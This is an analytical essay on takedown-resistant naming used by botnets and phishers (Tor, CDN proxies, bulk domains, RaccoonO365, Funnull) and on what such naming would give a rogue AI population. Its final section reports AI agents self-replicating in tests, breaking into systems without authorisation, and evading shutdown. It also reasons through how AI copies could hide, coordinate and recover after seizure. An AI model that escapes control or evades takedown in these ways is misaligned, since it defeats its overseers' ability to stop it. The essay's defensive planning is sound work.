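Tor is a network of volunteer relays that hides who is communicating with whom. A server inside it has an address ending in .onion, which its owner derives from a cryptographic key. No registry issues the address, so nobody can suspend it, and connecting to the server does not reveal its IP address. Police must find the server another way, for example through a mistake by its owner.

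Tor traffic can still reveal a botnet. In August and September 2013, the number of daily Tor users rose from about 1 million to more than 5 million, and the Tor Project concluded that a botnet was responsible. The botnet was Mevade, also called Sefnit, which had installed Tor on its victims' computers. Microsoft then used its security software to remove the malware and the copies of Tor that the malware had left behind. A company can also block Tor on its own network because the addresses of most relays are public, but this affects employees who use Tor for legitimate reasons.

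### Who can shut each design off?

| Design | Who can shut it off | What defenders can see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS, including DGAs | Registrars, registries and courts; resolver operators for their own users | Lookups, and the victims that contact a sinkhole | Strong: many takedowns, including Avalanche |
| Peer-to-peer | No single company; defenders can poison the peer lists | Many of the victims, because peers accept strangers | Strong for GameOver Zeus and Kelihos; tests on Sality show that some designs resist |
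| Blockchain | Nobody can delete the record; hosts can disconnect the server, and access companies can refuse requests | Every published change, but not who reads it | Limited: Glupteba shrank and returned; Kimwolf and EtherHiding are recent |
| Tor | Nobody can cancel the address; police can seize the server if they find it | Connections to Tor, but not the server's location | Limited: the Mevade case shows how to find and clean victims, not how to find the server |

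## Why did abusers move to content delivery networks and throwaway domains?

A botnet's controller needs a lasting name or address because infected machines keep coming back to it, but a phisher needs each victim to visit only once, so he can abandon a domain name after a day or two. He can also hide his server behind a commercial proxy, often for free. Between May 2024 and April 2025, Interisle counted 539,911 phishing attacks that used the network of Cloudflare, a proxy company. These made up 27% of the attacks in Interisle's data. Phishers had bought at least 37% of the year's phishing domains in bulk, up from 27% a year earlier.

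### Hiding behind a lawful company

A reverse proxy is a server that receives visitors' requests on behalf of a website. Content delivery networks (CDNs) consist largely of these servers, which honest companies use to speed up their sites and absorb floods of junk traffic. A phisher can also open a CDN account and point his domain at the network, often by using the CDN's own name servers. A lookup of the domain then returns the CDN's addresses, and its proxies fetch the page from his hidden server, as infected home computers do in single flux.

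A defender can block a home computer's address with little harm to anyone else, but blocking a CDN's address also cuts off the legitimate sites that share it.

| | Fast-flux network | Commercial proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $200 to $700 a month from the private sellers Godinho found in 2024 | Often nothing, since Cloudflare and others have free plans |
| Reliability | Infected machines drop out without warning | Professionals maintain the servers |
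| What outsiders see | Changing addresses on many home networks | The same addresses as many honest sites |
| Who knows where the real server is | The flux operator, who won't help the police | The proxy company, which has to obey courts in its own country |
| Who can end the service | The registrar or registry, or police who find the back-end server | The same parties, and the proxy company |

A commercial proxy hides a phisher better and costs less, but he depends on a company that can identify his server and close his account.

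The Cybercrime Information Center ranks Cloudflare first in its phishing data for May to July 2026, with 380,272 attacks, and Fastly, another CDN, second, with 60,879.

Phishers have also used gateways to the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a peer-to-peer network in which many computers can hold copies of a page, so no single host can delete it. Most browsers can reach the page only through a gateway, which has an ordinary domain name. Interisle counted 19,387 phishing sites on IPFS in 2023–24 and 7,898 the next year. Gateway operators share a list of content that they can refuse to serve, which may keep most victims from reaching a listed page even if copies remain on the network.

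### RaccoonO365

RaccoonO365 rented out phishing kits that imitated Microsoft's login page. A 30-day subscription cost $355 in cryptocurrency, and the group's private Telegram channel had 845 members in August 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025). Microsoft estimated that criminals had used the kits to steal at least 5,000 passwords and other login details in 94 countries since July 2024.

In December 2024 the group began to use Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' small programs on Cloudflare's machines. It used free accounts to place these programs in front of its phishing servers. The programs forwarded likely victims to the hidden servers and turned away visitors who looked like security scanners. This filtering also made complaints harder to verify, because an investigator who visited from a security company's network might see only an error message. The added layer was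 useful but not essential, since the thefts had started about five months before the group adopted it.

Cloudflare at first handled complaints about the RaccoonO365 phishing group one domain at a time. It realized this was not enough and began using patterns in the group's account sign-ups to find its other domains. Meanwhile, Microsoft sued and obtained a court order in New York to seize 338 websites, as reported in The Hacker News' *RaccoonO365 Phishing Network Shut Down* (2025). Between 2 and 4 September 2025, Cloudflare banned the domains it had identified, put warning pages in front of them, stopped the group's programs and suspended its accounts.

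The group could easily have worked around either action alone. It could have pointed the same names at another proxy if only Cloudflare had acted, or connected new names to its existing accounts if only Microsoft had acted by seizing the old ones.

The group had already told customers that it would "break free from Cloudflare", although its new control panel would still rely partly on Workers. On 5 September it announced that old links would stop working and that customers had to move to a new plan. Cloudflare published its account five days later, too soon to know how many customers had moved.

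### Funnull

Funnull, a company based in the Philippines, ran a CDN for criminals. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, Funnull bought IP addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to operators of fake investment sites. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) had described in January 2025 how criminals used Funnull to route their traffic through American cloud providers. This made the scam sites appear to be on a respectable network, both to visitors and in blocklist checks.

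Funnull also supplied website designs and generated domain names by algorithm. Defenders can extract a botnet's algorithm from its malware, but Funnull's customers sent victims links, so the algorithm did not have to be on victims' computers. Defenders could only look for patterns in the names Funnull had already registered.

When a provider tried to take a site down, Funnull's customers could quickly change both its domain name and its IP address. This resembles fast flux, although the Treasury does not say how often the addresses changed. Funnull's network probably would not have met the ICANN working group's definition of an attack network, because Funnull paid for its addresses instead of using hacked machines.

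The Treasury sanctioned Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, on 29 May 2025. It linked the company to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI. American victims had reported losses of more than $200 million, averaging over $150,000 each, which implies about 1,300 victims. The true number is probably much higher, since many people don't report such scams.

At the same time, the FBI published a list of more than 332,000 domains on Funnull's infrastructure, about 250 for each reported American victim. Even at $2 each, 250 domains cost $500, or a third of 1% of the average loss. This overestimates the number of domains needed for each theft, because Funnull also served gambling sites and victims in other countries, but it shows that the price of domains matters little to this kind of criminal.

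The sanctions prohibited Americans from doing business with Funnull, but it kept buying domain names, some from American registrars. In *Submission of Interisle research report*, Rose and Aaron (2026) examined the top-level domain .loan, which grew from 7,000 names in January 2024 to 132,258 in September 2025. They believe Funnull registered at least 100,000 of these, including much of the series from 00001.loan to 99999.loan. Most of Funnull's .loan names still worked after the sanctions, and it added thousands more.

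The registrars may not have known who the buyer was. But a customer who orders thousands of five-digit domain names is unlikely to want them for legitimate businesses, and a registrar can see the account, payment details and IP address behind the orders.

### Buying names in bulk

About three-quarters of phishing domains in recent years belonged to the attackers from the start, according to Strutt and Piscitello. Attackers who buy their own names can choose thousands of them at low prices. Rose and Aaron found names in several top-level domains on sale for less than $2, and some for as little as $0.49.

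Rose and Aaron checked the 85 million gTLD names registered in 2025 against security companies' blocklists. By May 2026, 8.5 million of them, or 10%, had been listed. They think the real share of malicious names may be close to 20%, because some had not yet been used and the lists miss others. That estimate depends on an ICANN study that found two more suspicious names for every three on a blocklist, a ratio that may not hold across the whole market.

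Of the blocklisted names registered in 2025, 88% came from bulk orders. The 37% from a year earlier covers only phishing domains, while the 88% also includes names used for malware, spam and other scams, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth in bulk buying. Both studies use the same basic test for a bulk order, which is at least ten reported names from one registrar with no more than about ten minutes between one registration and the next.

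That test works less well at large registrars. Dynadot, an American company, sold just over a million names in 2025 that later appeared on blocklists, or about two a minute. A test based on timing alone could group names bought by unrelated customers into one "bulk" order. Rose and Aaron say that names in a set usually also share name servers and a similar pattern, which makes such mistakes less likely. The method can also undercount, because it leaves out every name that no blocklist caught.

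The largest set in the study does look like one buyer's work. It consisted of 10,848 meaningless .bond names that the Japanese registrar GMO registered in about five hours and 19 minutes on 25 November 2025, or about 34 a minute. The study's figure is 106 a minute, perhaps because it includes names that never reached a blocklist. GMO registered more than a million .bond names that November and December, while it was offering them for about $0.75 each. At that price a million names cost $750,000, so whoever bought them had a lot of money to spend.

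Rose and Aaron also infer that many criminals now pay with real money. If they mostly used stolen cards, as phishers did in 2008, registrars would lose money on the refunds and would cancel far more names in the first few days, while registrars can still get their own fees back.

### Hours of use against hours of delay

In a study published in 2020, Adam Oest and colleagues tracked visits to phishing pages for a year. On average, 21 hours passed between the first and last victims' visits, and anti-phishing services detected the attack nine hours after the first visit. In 2008, phishing sites stayed online for an average of three to four and a half days. The two figures measure different things, because a site can stay online after its last victim visits.

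The table below assumes that a phisher runs 21-hour campaigns and that victims arrive at a steady rate. The second column shows how many victims a suspension or block would save if it took effect after the given delay. The last two columns show what it would cost to keep a site reachable for 30 days by replacing each name when it stops working, based on GMO's price for .bond and the usual .com wholesale price of $10.26.

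| Delay after the first visit | Victims saved | Names needed for 30 days | Cost at $0.75 | Cost at $10.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 720 | $540 | $7,387 |
| 9 hours | 57% | 80 | $60 | $821 |
| 24 hours | None | 30 | $22.50 | $308 |
| 3 days | None | 10 | $7.50 | $103 |

A registrar that acts within 24 hours would usually be considered prompt, but in this example that is too slow to protect anyone. Cutting the delay to one hour raises the phisher's monthly bill from $22.50 to $540, which is more than a RaccoonO365 subscription. Higher domain prices and faster responses multiply each other's effect, so together they could make low-value phishing unprofitable, though they would hardly affect a gang that takes $150,000 from one victim.

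Real victims don't arrive evenly. If most of them click soon after the message arrives, even a nine-hour delay saves far fewer than 57%.

Suspension is also rare for names that nobody reports to the registrar. Of the 76,892 blocklisted .loan names, only 7.2% left the DNS within their first year. Rose and Aaron found another 31,777 that appeared to belong to the same buyers, and all were still in place in September 2025. This is consistent with the finding that registrars act on more than 90% of abuse reports, because a blocklist entry is not a report to the registrar. Criminals seem to abandon names mainly because browsers, mail filters and protective resolvers have blocked them.

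Blocklists also miss many domains. Only 56.6% of the domains on the FBI's Funnull list ever appeared on the blocklists that Rose and Aaron monitored. Funnull made its domains harder to link to one another by splitting each series between registrars and top-level domains. In .pink, it registered the names 00044 to 00099 on one day through three companies.

Fast suspension also does little good if the registrar keeps selling to the same people. NiceNIC said that in April 2026 it suspended 79% of the domains it received complaints about. According to Rose and Aaron, 88% of the gTLD names NiceNIC registered in 2025 later appeared on blocklists.

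Some criminals let new domain names age before using them because filters distrust new ones. Help Net Security's *The assembly line behind 1.5 million malicious domains* (2026) reports that attackers used most of the names in a large sample from early 2026 within weeks. But blocklists added 2.3 million names from 2024 only in the second half of 2025. Spamhaus (2026) notes that people rarely use a domain for legitimate purposes within 24 hours of registering it, so a filter can block names less than a day old with few mistakes. Waiting avoids that filter at no extra cost, because the buyer has already paid for a full year.

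### The toll-road texts

Phishers don't always need a proxy. Interisle identified about 37,000 domains resembling the names of American toll services in a text-message scam that demanded unpaid road tolls. A Chinese group known as XinXin ran much of the scam through Lucid, a phishing service that sent messages from large collections of mobile phones. The messages travelled over Apple's iMessage and Android's RCS, so they avoided the filters phone companies apply to ordinary texts.

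The buyers registered about 24,000 of the domains with one Hong Kong registrar, Dominet. Investigators could see that about 12,300 of the sites were on IP addresses belonging to the Chinese company Tencent and 2,100 on Alibaba's. Cloudflare hid the location of another 7,600, about a fifth of the total. The other sites apparently didn't need to be hidden because the operation had so many domains, and each had to last only until people had read their messages.

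### How far is Cloudflare responsible?

Critics point out that Cloudflare has had more phishing attacks on its network than any other company in each of Interisle's yearly studies since 2022. Interisle complains that Cloudflare's proxy keeps investigators from seeing where a phishing site is really hosted. Cloudflare usually answers that it doesn't host most of these sites, can't delete a page from somebody else's server, and forwards complaints to the companies that can.

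The data largely support the claim about hosting. In 2024–25, 43,857 attacks, about 8% of those on Cloudflare's network, used addresses under Cloudflare's own domains, such as pages.dev and workers.dev. The share that ran on Cloudflare's machines must be higher, because customers can also connect Workers to their own domains. RaccoonO365 used Workers to control which visitors reached the phishing page, so Cloudflare's machines were running part of the attack as well as relaying it.

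The 27% share is weaker evidence against Cloudflare than it looks, because a company that serves a large part of the web will have many phishers among its customers, and Interisle doesn't compare the figure with Cloudflare's share of legitimate sites. Interisle also ranks networks by attacks per 10,000 IP addresses, and Cloudflare comes first with 2,004. But that measure is biased against proxies, because a proxy can put many sites behind one address, while a hosting company may give one customer several addresses.

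Phishing attacks using Cloudflare rose to 691,389 in the six months to July 2026, more than in the whole of 2024–25. But phishing as a whole has grown too. The 311,117 attacks using Cloudflare from February to April 2026 equal about 29% of all phishing attacks in an average quarter of 2025–26. If total phishing in those three months was close to that average, Cloudflare's share has hardly changed.

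Cloudflare's answer is least convincing about what it can do after a complaint. Forwarding a report to the hosting company helps if the company is honest, but a bulletproof host will ignore the report or warn the customer. Cloudflare can't delete the page, but it can stop relaying the page or show visitors a warning first, as it did with RaccoonO365. Either step protects victims immediately, even if the phisher later moves to another proxy. Cloudflare can also look for the customer's other accounts, which no outsider can do.

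Cloudflare has good reason to be cautious, because if it dropped customers after every accusation, anyone could use a false report to strip a site of its protection against attacks. It can guard against this by checking the evidence, and a fake bank login page is usually easy to recognise once the investigator can see it. A warning page is also easy to remove after a mistake. It seems reasonable to expect a proxy to act on clear phishing within hours and to leave harder disputes about content to the host or a court.

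### Did these methods replace fast flux?

There is strong evidence that phishers now make heavy use of commercial proxies and bulk-bought names, but only weak evidence that they switched to these from fast flux. Interisle's yearly figures start in May 2020, more than a decade after Storm, so they can't show that switch. They also count attacks by network and don't follow individual criminals.

Judging by Hu and colleagues' figures from 2009, most abusers had never used fast flux, so they could not have moved away from it. Throwaway names are about as old as fast flux, since spammers were already buying .cn domains in bulk in 2007 and 2008.

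The two approaches now seem to suit different customers. On the fast-flux network that Godinho followed in 2024, most of the domains with a known purpose controlled or delivered malware. A control server has to stay reachable for as long as the malware depends on it, and a lawful proxy company that found one would probably close the account. A phishing page can steal people's details before anyone complains. But the network that Silent Push joined as a customer in 2026 was also using fast flux for large-scale phishing.

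## What would resilient naming give a rogue AI population?

A rogue AI population is a group of copies of an AI system that run, pay for themselves and spread outside any human's control. Unlike every service described so far, it would have no people behind it to choose registrars, pay the bills and risk arrest. A domain name that survives takedowns would help the copies reach the public. It would help much less with keeping in touch with each other, hiding or recovering from a seizure, and it would not supply computers or money. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have reported a rogue AI that kept a domain name working while defenders tried to suspend it, so most of the argument rests on what human criminals have done.

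### The scenario

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). It concerns AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks) that acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the result as a "shadow population". An organisation believes it has switched off its agents, but copies keep running and nobody can stop them all.

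*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) explains how such copies might support themselves:

1. An agent earns money, which it receives in a cryptocurrency wallet that it controls.
2. It spends the money on computing, storage and fees, and keeps a reserve for bad periods.
3. When it has saved more than a copy costs, it rents another machine and installs one.

A public name matters mainly in the first step, because customers have to find the agent.

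OpenAI and Anthropic once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that called for safeguards. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI has since moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases, and that Anthropic dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026.

### What agents have managed so far

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, divided replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping access to that machine. AISI's *RepliBench* tested seven models on 20 groups of tasks in 2025. The best model was more likely than not to succeed within ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups. All the models failed a simple identity check, for which they had to produce a selfie and a matching forged ID. AISI expected later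 models to do much better on this check because image generation was improving.

The success rate on 11 of the 20 groups rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models in summer 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access to machines. Keeping access is the closest of the four to a flux operator's work, and one of its tasks was to build a control network across several machines. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without being noticed.

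Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in 2026 by telling agents to break into a vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model on it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. Neither could copy its own weights, so they copied an open-weight model, which anybody can download. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, copied itself in 33% of runs. In one longer test, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

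These servers were easy targets because each had one simple flaw and no other defences, and the researchers told the agents where to find them. The team thinks the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers whose graphics processors (GPUs) were powerful enough to run the model. The chain did not depend on public domain names, because each machine had a local file with the next target's address.

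*Signals in the Noise* (June 2026), citing AISI's work from 2025, still described agents as unable to replicate fully on their own with publicly available techniques. This may already have understated their abilities, given the jump from 6% to 81% in Palisade's tests, though those tests left out some of the hardest steps.

A rogue model might not need a data centre either. Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, according to an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 400-token reply, about 300 words, would take 17 minutes. In a separate test with devices that Anthropic had made easy to break into, a larger model installed AI software on all eight targets in four of five trials. That model ran elsewhere, so the test did not show that a model on a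 TV box could spread by itself.

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic entered real computer systems without authorisation during tests or research, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. AISI also saw agents take unsanctioned actions online, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes a full escape, which he calls hypothetical, from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, which have both happened.

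The closest known case outside a laboratory is an agent caught by the security company Symantec. It looked for other people's exposed AI systems and used them to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval, and Symantec thought each break-in could pay for the next. But people built the agent, chose its goals and could presumably collect the proceeds. Symantec did not say how many victims the agent had.

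### Reaching customers and victims

A resilient name would help a rogue AI most when it sells services, because returning buyers need a link that still works. Fast flux can keep one name working through the loss of many servers. The name also makes the AI less dependent on marketplace and social network companies, which can close its accounts.

Resilient naming would help a rogue AI most if its income depended on repeat customers. If it sold monthly subscriptions, for example, it would lose those customers if it lost its domain name, unless it had another way to contact them. Scams need each victim to visit only once, so an AI running them can use throwaway domains as phishers do.

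Defenders can find any name that the public can find. A popular service attracts complaints. Each complaint gives the registrar a reason to look at the account, and fast flux would not prevent a suspension.

### Contact among copies

Copies can keep in touch without a public name. An agent that installs a copy can give it the agent's own address and the addresses of other copies. This list would resemble GameOver Zeus's peer lists, and defenders could poison it in the same way. Botnets have also found their controllers through blockchains and Tor.

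Cutting off communication among the copies would also disrupt them less than it disrupts a botnet. An infected computer usually does little new harm without orders, but a copy of an AI model can make its own decisions. Air and colleagues found that a copy with its own weights needed nothing from outside once the transfer was complete. If defenders sinkholed every name the copies used, the copies could no longer share money or plans through those names, but each could continue alone.

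A sinkhole would still help defenders find the machines running the AI copies, so that hosting companies and internet providers could disconnect them. Breaking the link to the controller already protects many victims of an ordinary botnet. But AI copies can make their own decisions without a controller, so the main task is to find and disconnect their machines.

Some agents would be easier to stop because they query a model on someone else's server, as Symantec's agent did. The server's owner can end an agent's access, whatever domain names the agent has.

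### Hiding the machines that run the model

The proxies in a fast-flux network or commercial CDN can hide a server from the public, but not from the company that owns the hardware. That company knows who rents the machine and how they pay, and can see how much data enters and leaves.

A model that fills several GPUs is also harder to conceal than a phishing page. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests took up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues list large transfers, unusual GPU use and new model-serving software as signs that a host could look for. They add that a host might miss these signs because the agents used several methods to copy files and many legitimate customers also move large models.

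Avalanche's three layers of servers delayed investigators for years but did not stop them. The outer machines in such a network are cheap to replace because they only pass on traffic. Machines that can run a capable model cost much more, so an AI population would probably have fewer of them, and losing one would matter more. Those machines are worth tracing even if it takes a long time, as were the motherships behind early fast-flux networks.

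Consumer devices might change this. A model spread over TV boxes in people's homes has no hosting company to disconnect it, and the owners may never check the devices. At 0.39 tokens a second, it would be too slow to earn much, but a copy could remain available for later use.

### Recovering after a seizure

If defenders seized the population's names and most of its machines, the surviving copies would need a way to find each other, and their customers would need a new link. Botnets solved the first problem with domain generation algorithms (DGAs), but defenders who had the malware could compute the same names, as they did for Avalanche.

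A rogue AI population would face the same difficulty. If every copy knows where to meet after a disaster, any captured copy can give the meeting place away. The risk grows with the population. If defenders have a 1% chance of capturing any particular copy, independently of the others, they have a 63% chance of capturing at least one of 100 copies and a 95% chance of capturing at least one of 300. Symantec's agent showed how easily this can happen when it sent its entire instruction set to the company's decoy.

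Digital signatures would help a rogue AI population less than they helped GameOver Zeus, whose human operators alone held the signing key. A population without human operators has nobody outside it to hold the key. If every copy can sign instructions, defenders can get a key by capturing any one of them. Limiting signing to a few copies makes the rest depend on those few.

Instead of following a fixed rule, copies could try to guess which name the others would choose. Copies of one model may reason alike, which would help them choose the same name. But defenders with a captured copy could run it many times in isolation and see which names it chose. This is conjecture, and nobody seems to have tested how well copies could find each other or how well defenders could predict their choices.

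None of this brings the customers back, because people don't compute a list of domain names and try each one. Unless the AI has kept their contact details or advertises elsewhere, it has to attract new customers, much as a phisher has to send another round of spam.

### Computing power and money

Domain names would be a small part of a rogue population's costs. The table compares Palisade's figures for renting GPUs with the earlier estimates for keeping a site reachable by replacing its domain names. The GPU costs are based on running the machines for 720 hours a month.

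| Expense | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|
| One A100 GPU, enough for the small Qwen model | $720 to $1,440 |
| Two H100 GPUs, enough for the larger one | $3,600 to $5,760 |
| Cheap names ($0.75), if each lasts a day | $22.50 |
| .com names ($10.26), if each lasts a day | $308 |
| Cheap names, if each lasts an hour | $540 |
| .com names, if each lasts an hour | $7,387 |

When registrars take a day to suspend a domain name, replacing cheap names adds about 2% to 3% to the cost of the smallest setup. If they suspend names within an hour, replacement adds at least 38%, and .com names would cost far more than the computing. Fast suspension could therefore make an honest or barely profitable business unviable, but it would hardly affect an AI that steals large sums or runs on hacked machines, which cost it nothing.

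### An identity that a registrar accepts

*Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that these systems will depend on cryptocurrency because they are not natural persons and would struggle to open bank accounts. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also identifies a particular weakness of current models at identity verification, a finding apparently based on tests from 2025.

Registrars are much easier to get past than banks, since a false name and a working email address are often enough. Models were generally good at AISI tasks like opening an account with a cloud company, which included simulated email and text-message checks. The failed selfie test is better evidence of whether an AI could get a bank account than of whether it could get a domain name.

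Registrars have also begun to sell to software agents. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026) announced that an agent could open an account, buy a domain name and publish a site on a user's behalf. The process has four main steps:

1. A person signs in to Stripe, a payments company, and tells the agent what to build.
2. Stripe confirms the person's identity to Cloudflare, which creates an account or asks for access to an existing one.
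3. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number.
4. The agent registers the name and receives the credentials it needs to publish the site.

The person has to accept Cloudflare's terms, and by default the agent can spend no more than $100 a month with any one provider. That buys nine .com names at the wholesale price. Even at $0.75 a name, the buyer who apparently registered 10,848 .bond names in one day would have spent about $8,100, more than 81 times the limit.

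OSIR's *Your AI Agent Can Now Buy the Domain Too* (2026) describes a similar service from another registrar. The assistant suggests a name, the user confirms, and the registration takes about three seconds. According to NiceNIC's *Domain APIs for AI Agents*, which also covers purchases by AI assistants, customers can fund their balance with cryptocurrency.

These services show that an agent can register a domain, but in the first two a person is the customer and has agreed to the purchase. If something goes wrong, investigators can start with that person. The obvious danger is that an agent will use someone's account without their consent, as human criminals already do with stolen cards and hacked registrar accounts. A spending limit reduces the damage, and the registrar would reduce it further by asking the owner to confirm large orders through another channel. Payment in cryptocurrency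 makes the buyer harder to trace unless the registrar checks the customer in some other way.

Tools for AI agents are another form of the software access that the INFERMAL study linked to abuse, so ICANN's planned rule on such access for new customers should cover them, whether a person or an agent makes the requests.

### Naming systems built for agents

Several groups have proposed directories in which agents can find and check each other. They differ in how much power they give to whoever runs them:

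| System | How it works | Who could cut an agent off |
|---|---|---|
| DNS-AID | Gives agents ordinary domain names that include what they can do | Registrars and registries, as with any domain |
| Agent Name Service (ANS) | Combines domain names with digital certificates and requires agents to renew | The same parties, and probably whoever issues the certificates |
| AgentDNS | Uses a central root server for registration, search, billing and access | The operator of the root server |
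| .agent on Handshake | Records names on a blockchain and lets agents register and renew by themselves | No ICANN registry |

*Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (2026) describes the first two as extensions of the existing DNS, so they keep its points of control. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and Habler, 2025) includes a formal process for registration and renewal. A registry could end an agent's registration by refusing to renew it, but this would be slow. Revoking the agent's certificate should be quicker, if other agents check whether certificates are still valid.

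The design in *AgentDNS* (2025) would give its operator more power than any DNS registry has. Requests to an agent pass through the root system's proxy, so the operator could stop the traffic immediately instead of waiting for caches to expire. A mistaken or politically motivated block would therefore do more harm. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) also proposes that a root body govern which agents others can trust.

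A rogue AI can stay out of these systems. They would restrain it only if other agents and the businesses that run them refused to deal with anyone unregistered. GoDaddy, a large registrar, gives agents in its ANS registry a badge showing they are verified, according to TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?*. Such a badge becomes useful when most legitimate agents have one, and there is no sign yet that they do.

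The .agent names on Handshake take the opposite approach. Headless Domains' *.agent Launches Today*, a press release from the seller, says that agents can register and renew names autonomously and that proof of human backing is optional. ICANN contracts do not cover these names, and registries cannot suspend them. But ordinary resolvers do not look up Handshake names, so most people could not open a site that had no other address. The names could still be useful to agents that trade with one another, if enough of those agents support Handshake.

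### Would a tireless operator win?

Human operators sleep, quarrel and make mistakes, whereas an AI agent could check its domain names every minute, read each registrar's rules, replace whatever had failed and answer complaints in any language. Courts and registries would still act no faster than they do now. The Brand Registry Group's *dotBrand Domains as Trust Infrastructure in the Age of AI* warns that agents can automate phishing domains and exploit registrars' procedures. The group promotes closed top-level domains for brand owners as an answer, so it stands to gain from the warning.

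The gain may be smaller than it sounds, because criminals such as Avalanche's operators automated much of this work long ago. An AI would add most where a script fails, for example when a registrar changes its sign-up process or asks an unexpected question. Keeping a system running was also one of the models' weakest areas in AISI's 2025 tests, though those models are now old.

Constant upkeep also leaves traces. Avalanche's regular health checks gave investigators a way to map the network, and an agent that checked more often would give them more traffic to study. Buying names quickly is also of limited use. An agent may need only three seconds to register a domain, but it must wait 24 hours to get past a mail filter that rejects names less than a day old. It could avoid the delay by buying names in advance, but somebody might notice the pattern before it uses them.

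Defenders also have automatic tools, such as protective resolvers, which work quickly once somebody has decided to block a name. Deciding takes longer, especially when the evidence has to pass through a court or between countries.

Delay could be more serious if the population copies itself. The small Qwen model succeeded in one of every three runs, so the population would grow only if the average copy made more than three attempts before defenders disconnected it. In the test across three continents, each step took about 54 minutes. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, defenders would have to disconnect the average copy within about 2 hours and 40 minutes to stop the growth. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Defenders should have more time in practice, because real servers are much harder to find and enter than the ones in the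 test. But registrars could not stop the growth by suspending domain names, because the copies do not need names to spread.

Police would also have nobody to arrest, unlike in the Avalanche and Kelihos cases, so defenders would have to find the machines.

Defenders would have one advantage they lack against botnets, because the company that trained or deployed the AI would usually want to help, unlike a botnet's author. It could explain how the system works, supply its records and test how the model behaves when it loses a name. If somebody has modified an open-weight model, there may be no such company, or it may know little about the modified version.

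### What responders should prepare

Evidence from human crime supports some preparations, which would be worthwhile even if no AI ever escapes. Others depend on guesses about how a rogue population would behave.

| Preparation | Who would do it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Limit bulk orders by new customers, including orders through agents | Registrars | Evidence that software access and low prices go with more abuse by people |
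| Agree in advance how to block a long list of names across many countries | Registries, police and ICANN | Evidence from Conficker and Avalanche |
| Act on names, proxies and model servers at the same time | Police, hosts and registries | Analogy with GameOver Zeus, which had two ways to recover |
| Preserve a copy of the system before wiping a machine | Hosts and cloud companies | Analogy with DGAs, and Symantec's capture of an agent's instructions |
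| Run a captured copy in isolation to predict which names others will use | AI developers and government institutes | Conjecture |

Any plan should put hosting providers first, because they can stop a copy of the AI from running, while a registrar can only make it harder to reach. Hosting providers need contacts at the main AI developers and a quick way to check whether a suspicious model server belongs to an ordinary customer.

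Responders will often not know at first whether an AI is responsible. After a series of outages in November 2026, the US Secretary of Homeland Security repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might have caused them, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity. The outages also drew attention to what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September, warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet.

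A registrar does not need to settle this question to act on phishing or malware. Its duty under ICANN's contract depends on how the name is used, and a fake bank login page is phishing whether a person or a program runs it.

The harder case is a rogue AI that sells something lawful, such as translation, to pay for its computers. If it rents those computers honestly, its website falls outside ICANN's definition of DNS abuse, so the 2024 rules would not require a registrar to act. False contact details might still give the registrar a reason to suspend the name. Otherwise defenders would probably need a court order, and governments should decide beforehand who could ask for one and on what legal ground.
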